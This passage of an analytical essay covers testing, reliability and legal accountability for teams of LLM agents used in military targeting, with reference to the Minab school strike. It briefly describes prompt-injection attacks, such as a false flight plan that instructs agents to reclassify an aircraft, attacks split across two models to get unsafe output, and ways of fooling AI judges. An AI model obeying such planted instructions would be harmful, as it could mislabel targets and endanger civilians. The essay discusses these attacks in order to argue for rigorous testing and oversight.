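If an orchestrator shortens "probably a drone, poor signal" to "drone", every later agent receives a guess as if it were a fact. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far an error spreads by planting an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. They ran the test in six popular frameworks, which are toolkits for building teams of agents. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with agents assigned to review the work.

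Their model of the process gives a simple condition for an error to grow in its early stages:

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

- $\beta$ is the probability that one agent's message leads its recipient to adopt the error in a given round.
- $\rho(A)$ measures how densely messages connect the agents. It is 3 for four agents that all write to one another.
- $\delta$ is the share of agents holding the error that drop it in each round.

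If $\beta$ is 0.2 in that team of four, the error grows unless at least 60% of the agents holding it correct themselves each round. In the structures that Xie and colleagues tested, the estimated share was never above 2.5%.

Where the error started also mattered. In one framework with a central supervisor, a notice planted with the supervisor reached the whole team, while one planted with a worker reached only about 10% of it. Testers at the airfield should therefore check the orchestrator's assumptions before the camera agent's. The experiment was a harsh test because developers train models to follow instructions, and agents might be less likely to accept a doubtful radar label.

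A team of agents can succeed despite making mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates between agents with 500 successful ones. About 91% of the successful debates also contained an error, and faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups. The groups differed more in recovery, which went wrong in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones.

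Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Giving agents access to evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%. These results suggest that an armed force should test whether agents abandon a wrong label when they receive contrary evidence, and should give them a second sensor before adding a fourth reviewer. Agents built from the same model may also have the same weaknesses.

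An enemy can cause any of these failures on purpose. A language model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction, so an enemy could file a false flight plan whose remarks include an instruction to classify the aircraft as a medical flight. A check of the document's format would not catch this. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on communication between agents succeeded up to 100% of the time against designs without adequate safeguards.

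Testers have to attack the whole organisation, because testing each agent separately can miss weaknesses that appear when an attacker uses several together. Richard and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3% of the time, but succeeded 43% of the time by splitting the work between them. Even after testing the whole organisation, an enemy may find a method the testers missed and use it repeatedly.

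### What a run of successes can show

Suppose the agents take twenty steps to get from a radar report to a recommendation, and each step is correct 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty steps are correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Almost one recommendation in five would involve at least one error, although some errors would be harmless.

Real errors are not independent. If a corrupted radar feed were the only cause of error, all twenty steps might fail together in one mission out of 100 and succeed in the other 99. Each step would still be 99% reliable, but the one bad mission would contain twenty errors that appear to confirm one another. A step can also be less reliable in a long sequence than when tested alone. If the success rate of each step slips to 98% as the log grows, the chance that all twenty succeed falls to 67%. Testers therefore need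 to run the whole sequence instead of multiplying the success rates of its steps.

They also need to run it more than once. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. Models that could do a task often failed it on some runs. Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases, up to mid-2026, even though accuracy rose considerably. Most models coped with faulty tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The tasks were web research and customer service, so the scores do not carry over to air defence, but sensitivity to wording could matter there too, because an officer may well phrase the same order differently on different occasions.

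Now suppose the whole organisation completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is:

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If an organisation of agents fails 1% of the time, the chance that it completes 300 trials without a failure is 4.9%. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%. The rate could still be just below 1%, which would mean about ten wrong recommendations over 1,000 targets. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

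Even this holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the software nearly always gives the same answer to the same scenario, the testers have learned little more than they would from 30 trials, and the failure rate could be almost 10%.

Aviation has a much stricter target. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and that demonstrating this by trials alone would take about three billion faultless hours. Aviation can also rely on flight-critical software that behaves the same way each time, and on analysis of how parts might fail. Developers cannot yet inspect a language model's workings in that way, so testers mainly have to observe what it does.

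### Narrower claims and the tests behind them

Richard and colleagues find that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims. They think several of these are achievable if the methods mature, including claims about a limited mission, sequences of actions, rules that software enforces and variation between runs.

A limited number of trials is more informative when the mission envelope is narrow. Developers of self-driving cars already state the roads, speeds and weather for which they test. At the airfield, testers might choose three kinds of weather, three levels of jamming, four numbers of incoming objects, and friendly aircraft either present or absent. That gives 72 combinations, so 300 trials would cover each about four times. The results would support using the agents at that airfield under those conditions,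 but not in a city or at sea. An enemy, unlike the weather, will try to create conditions outside the envelope, so testers also have to check that the system detects such conditions and hands control back to a person.

Judging the whole sequence of actions can reveal when agents reached a correct answer in an unsafe way. If they recommend holding fire on a light aircraft but never repeated the civilian radio query, they may have guessed well. Fixed code can check whether they repeated the query. It is harder to grade whether they weighed the evidence sensibly, and developers often use another AI model as the judge. Richard and colleagues report that no such judge performed well on every type of task in the first benchmark with expert-labelled logs. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. These judges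 can help choose which logs a person should read, but they should not be used to certify a weapon.

Testers can also plant errors where one agent hands work to another and measure how many reach the officer's screen. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis of more than 1,600 runs that identified 14 failure modes, grouped into poor specifications, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking. Richard and colleagues suggest using these modes as a checklist for planting faults. This would show which known errors the team catches, but it would not reveal kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

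Some changes in the agents' behaviour appear only after weeks of use. To detect them, engineers could keep an unchanged copy of the approved system and give it a sample of the live reports. If the copy and the working system start to recommend different things, something in the working system has changed, perhaps its accumulated memory. The comparison doesn't show which is right, since the working system may have learned something useful.

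Monitoring error rates directly is slow. If the rate tripled from 1% to 3%, analysts who checked 300 recommendations would expect nine errors instead of three. An alarm set at eight errors would rarely go off while the rate was still 1%, but it would miss the tripled rate about a third of the time. Analysts would also have to find out what each object really was, which can take weeks in a war.

Ordinary approval lasts until somebody declares a change, which works poorly for software that changes through its memory. Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining risk. The airfield's approval might lapse after a month, or earlier if engineers install a new model, add an agent or see behaviour outside the normal range. Regulators could authorise some small changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration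 does for medical devices.

Letting approval expire stops a force from relying indefinitely on old test results, though it doesn't show that a system is safe. Nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a new test. A force would also be under pressure to waive the rule in wartime, so it should decide beforehand what happens when approval lapses. It could, for instance, let the agents continue to watch and give alerts but stop them from recommending shots.

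### Human staffs are not certified this way either

Supporters of delegation can reply that no army puts a headquarters staff through 300 scenarios and counts its failures. Staff officers also drop doubts from summaries, trust old records and produce plans that clash. Repeated human reviews failed to catch the false record at Minab. If agents must prove a very low failure rate and staffs need not, a force could keep using human staffs even when they are more dangerous than the agents.

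This is a good argument against demanding perfection. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also says that agent teams often fail much as human teams do, though these failures can be more common in agent teams. The fair standard is whether agents do better than the staff they would replace.

Armed forces assess people through courses, exercises and years of supervised work, and the results stay informative for longer than test results for agents. A major who did well in May is much the same officer in August, whereas the agents may be running on a different model by then. Commanders also have long experience of how tired or frightened officers go wrong, but little of software that can solve a hard problem and then fail when someone rephrases the order.

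Agents are far easier to test than a human staff. Engineers can run 3,000 simulated nights in parallel and erase the agents' memory after each one, while people would get tired and remember the earlier answers. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence about agents, because the evidence is easier to collect and a flaw could affect every headquarters that uses the same model.

### What an armed force would need to publish

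Braga and colleagues propose measuring a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise. Besides the cost of human oversight, they would report:

- how much sooner commanders receive options than with the present staff process;
- how many recommendations match courses of action that experts defined, and how many of the experts' options the agents miss;
- the share of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence;
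- how often planted instructions succeed, and how often the system detects that agents have strayed from their task.

They would also show how reliability changes as tasks get longer. These are good measures, but they would not settle the question without details of how the force ran the tests. The force should publish the number of distinct scenarios, the number of runs of each, and every serious failure. The tests should cover the complete organisation in the version that units will use, and include inherited logs that contain errors. Attackers who know the design should try to deceive the organisation. A human staff should face the same scenarios, and the force should repeat the tests after each major update and after several months of use.

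If the agents made clearly fewer serious errors than the staff over 3,000 varied scenarios, and still did so after updates and months of accumulated memory, there would be a strong case for letting them act within the conditions tested. If they did well only with fresh memories and inputs free of deception, relying on limits set in advance would be unsafe for that task. Requiring an officer's approval would also be a weak remedy, unless the officer had information that the agents had not filtered.

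If a force worries that publishing failures would help its enemies, it could publish its test methods and failure rates but keep the details of successful attacks secret. An independent body with access to the full records could check what the force published.

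## Who answers for a delegated decision

An organisation of agents could pass all of these tests and still get a civilian killed. Suppose the airfield's agents label the slow object an armed drone, the officer approves the shot, and the object turns out to be a light aircraft with an instructor and a student aboard. The officer is the obvious person to blame but saw only a label, and the people who built and configured the system never saw the aircraft.

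### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible. But if the machine changes its own behaviour, Matthias reasoned, neither can predict what it will do, so blaming them is unfair. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can be held responsible.

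Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft, run by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The officer who sent the aircraft did not order this attack and could not foresee it.
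3. The programmers did not choose it, because the aircraft acted on reasons of its own.
4. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.
5. So nobody can justly bear responsibility, and using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow allows for accidents. A weapon fails his condition only if it is typically impossible to find someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He bases the condition on respect for the enemy, and adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

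The premise about the officer is weaker than it looks. If trials found one wrong label in 100, the commander who switched the agents on beside a town could foresee that they would eventually mislabel something, even though nobody at the airfield could foresee that they would mislabel this aircraft on this night. That is enough to make the commander answer for using them there and for the limits on their use. The premise is stronger when agents fail in a way nobody has seen before. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that agents in battle-management systems may behave in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain. A commander who insisted on thorough tests might not be to blame for such a failure, but would be if they had skipped the tests.

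The premise about the makers fits an organisation of agents badly, because people make so many of its choices. Somebody typed in the value of each threat, somebody left the conflict level at last week's setting, and somebody designed a report form with no field for doubt. A commander also gave the agents their goal. Sparrow himself argues that people escape responsibility only to the extent that a machine acts on its own ends. His argument is therefore much stronger against a future machine with its own ends than against the agents that armed forces are now buying.

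The premise about punishment seems right for current software, and even Nichols, the Air Force officer who would command agents as subordinates, concedes it.

In practice, blame is more often hard to assign because many people each contributed a little. An analyst, a designer, a commander and the officer may all have made small mistakes, none bad enough to deserve the blame for two deaths. An armed force can reduce this problem by assigning duties beforehand. One named officer could answer for the threat values, another for the age of the data, and another for accepting each new model. Investigators would then know which officer was responsible for a neglected duty.

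Blame is also only part of what people want. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish the problem of having nobody to blame from the problems of having nobody who can explain a decision, nobody who accounts for it to the public, and nobody who feels a duty to prevent harm. A government can give the families a full explanation even if nobody deserves punishment, and it can defend the failure rate it accepted when it put the system into service.

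Crootof points out that US military contractors are indemnified from product liability, so taxpayers, troops and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. This accountability gap is unrelated to machine learning, and lawmakers could change the indemnity rule without settling any philosophical question about autonomy.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

The opposite danger is that the wrong person gets all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its designers.

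In 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker and ten sailors died. Crootof attributes the accident to a confusing navigation interface. The ship's captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty the following year. The charge had some basis, since a captain is responsible for the crew's training. The Navy later decided to replace touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, but the people who had approved the touch screens apparently faced no charge.

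The Patriot director whose order led to the loss of an F-18 in 2003 was in a similar position, because a badly designed standby procedure turned that order into permission to fire.

Sparrow accepted that human approval would avoid the responsibility gap for a while, though he expected military pressure to remove that approval eventually. But an "approve" button can easily create a moral crumple zone, in which the person who pressed it is blamed for a mistake they may have had no real chance to prevent. Investigators could test for this by showing 20 other trained officers the same screen for the same forty seconds. If 18 of them approve the shot, the original officer was not unusually careless, and the investigators should examine the screen, the data and the training. The other officers must not know that the case went wrong, or they will look much harder than they would on an ordinary shift.

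### Crimes by individuals

Not every breach of the rules of war is a war crime. Rona (2026), who helped draft the document that defines the elements of crimes for the International Criminal Court, explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters deliberately left out failure to take precautions because they considered the standard too vague to justify criminal punishment. An officer who fails to verify a target can therefore break the law without committing a crime under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty.

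The statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that even gross negligence does not meet this standard of intent. It is less clear whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is enough. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites a 2003 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. But Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, finds that international tribunals accept recklessness only under specific, limited conditions.

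The US military generally reads "willfully" as "deliberately". It declined to call its 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, a war crime because it reserved the term for intentional acts.

Dereliction of duty is a lesser charge under US military law. Prosecutors must show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They need not show that anyone meant to hit civilians. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge for a failure like the one at Minab, but notes that it covers only uniformed personnel. It would not apply to a civilian analyst, a defence secretary or a supplier's engineer.

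### Commanders and states

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can also be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. For civilian superiors, prosecutors must show that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Just Security applies this stricter test to commanders in general, which makes prosecuting them look harder than it does in the statute's text.

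This doctrine fits agents poorly because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and software cannot commit one. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that operators and commanders would usually escape direct liability too, unless prosecutors could show that they intended to misuse the weapon. A commander who treats agents as subordinates, as Nichols recommends, would not be criminally liable for their mistakes the way a commander can be for a lieutenant's crimes. Prosecutors would have to base the case on the commander's own decision to use the agents.

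State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. This applies whether they used a rifle or an orchestrator, and nobody has to identify a guilty individual. Rona lists compensation and restitution among the possible remedies, although a court or commission must first have jurisdiction.

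Crootof observes that a state bears no responsibility without a wrongful act, so the victims of a genuine accident have no legal remedy. She proposes compensation schemes that would not depend on proving a crime. Governments sometimes pay anyway. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. The United States called the bombing a mistake and later agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

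### Whether decision-support software needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to decide, before they use a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own policies require legal reviews of weapons.

Lawyers disagree about whether software like Maven needs the legal review that weapons get. It destroys nothing by itself, and no government reviews maps or spreadsheets as weapons. But a program that nominates and ranks thousands of targets affects who dies far more than a map does, and it is reasonable to call such a program part of a force's method of fighting. Reviewers could check, for example, whether the software shows users how old a target record is.

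Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) suggests a way to avoid the dispute. The duty to verify targets applies to every attack, whatever lawyers call the software. If software shapes the decision, commanders must therefore assess its reliability as well as the target. This argument is persuasive, but a commander cannot test a language model in the middle of a campaign. Somebody has to test it beforehand and again after major updates, which is much the same as a weapons review.

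### Minab as an honest mistake, recklessness or institutional failure

Legal commentators broadly agree that the United States probably broke the law when it struck the school in Minab based on an outdated record. Rona and Just Security point to the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Planners had time to do that because the school was a fixed building. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, cites a statement by more than 100 US-based experts who considered the strike a likely violation, and possibly a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

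The consequences depend on what investigators can establish about people's knowledge:

| What investigators might find | Individual liability | US responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Staff made proper checks and a reasonable mistake | None | Disputed, because the US view is that a reasonable, good-faith belief satisfies the law |
| Staff carelessly skipped a check | Probably no war crime, but possibly dereliction of duty | Yes, for failing to take precautions |
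| Someone knew the building might well be civilian and went ahead | A war crime under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, but probably not under the US one | Yes |
| Nobody involved knew about the school, but leaders knew that many records were years out of date | Hard to prove, and stronger against the leaders than against the reviewer | Probably |

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran judged the US strike to be reckless, concluding that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in Reuters, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). Although the hit was precise, the mission classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack, a term the law also uses for attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective.

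The mission's evidence is much stronger on what happened than on what Americans knew. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026) says the mission used satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and interviews with 73 people for a report that also covered Iran's crackdown on protesters. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. They therefore had to infer what US staff knew largely from the failure to check. Their standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is also well below the proof a criminal court needs.

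The best public evidence of recklessness comes from a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) summarises the testimony. Internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but analysts routinely warned senior personnel that records had gone years without review. By this account, the agency's leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. If this is true, they knew about the general danger, though not necessarily about this building.

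Approving a large operation can be reckless even if the commander knows only the target list's overall error rate. Suppose planners know that five records in 1,000 describe places that have become civilian. An officer who approves one target takes a 0.5% risk of hitting a civilian site. If the errors are independent, a commander who approves all 1,000 without further checks has a 99% chance of hitting at least one. Any large bombing campaign would look reckless by that reasoning alone, so it also matters how easily the commander could have reduced the risk. A small team could have checked the first day's entire list in Iran within days. So the reviewer might have made an honest mistake while the person who approved the list was reckless.

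In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo says that platforms such as Maven can flag old data and prompt further checks. If the military fed the system outdated data, she argues, failing to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The inquiry into responsibility would then include a person who had switched off a warning months earlier. Bo also thinks the failures were so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff at least consciously accepted the risk. That goes too far on the public evidence, because a reviewer who saw only the false label may not have known there was any risk to accept.

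Woodcock and Dorsey warn that the legal standard for commanders could gradually weaken. The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would do. If reviewing hundreds of targets a day becomes normal, courts and military lawyers may come to treat a hurried check as reasonable, and more civilian deaths would then count as honest mistakes.

Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit and before the second. If an injured teacher is right that less than a minute passed, nobody could have done much in between, and the relevant decision was the earlier one to send more than one missile at a building that nobody had properly checked.

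Prosecutions look unlikely for now. Rona notes that neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and he expects no criminal investigation under the present US administration. He argues that a later one could still prosecute under the US War Crimes Act, because no time limit applies to war crimes that cause death. He reads the act as covering failures to protect schools, although the treaty article it incorporates mentions buildings for religion, art, science and charity but not schools. He also thinks the people who set the policies face more legal risk than whoever launched the missile, who would be liable only for following an order that they knew was unlawful or that was manifestly unlawful.

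### The records an investigator would need

An investigator cannot distinguish an honest mistake from recklessness without knowing what people saw and when they saw it. For each strike, an armed force would have to keep records of:

- **The recommendation:** what the software proposed, how highly it ranked the target, and which version produced the result.
- **The data:** every source behind the recommendation, with the date when someone last checked it.
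- **The review:** who opened the entry, which images they looked at, how long they spent, and how many other targets were waiting.
- **The settings:** who changed target values, filters or warnings about old data, and when.
- **The warnings:** who had reported that a record or tool was unreliable, and who received the report.

The settings at Minab would show whether somebody had turned off a warning, and the review log would show whether anyone had compared old and new images. The reports of unreliable records would matter most in judging recklessness, because they could show which leaders knew about the backlog.

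No treaty appears to require this full set of records. States must investigate suspected war crimes, and Just Security cites Pentagon rules that require staff to report and investigate possible violations. But investigators may have to ask who saw a warning that nobody was required to record. The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk civilian systems but exempts military ones. The Senate panel's proposed record-keeping rule would fill part of the gap.

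Even good records may stay secret. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* argues that victims' families and international investigators have no legal means to make a state disclose its targeting data, AI recommendations or chain of approval. Some secrecy is justified, but an inspector outside the chain of command could see the full logs, as with test results. Bo mentions blockchain-based audit trails, which make later changes easier to detect. Giving the inspector a copy of the logs that the command cannot edit would provide much of the same protection.

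Records can also create a moral crumple zone if they cover only the last person to approve a strike. A log showing only that an officer spent 20 seconds on a target makes the officer look careless. If the log also shows that 300 targets were waiting and who ordered the officer to clear them by dawn, investigators can trace the short review to that order and the person who gave it.
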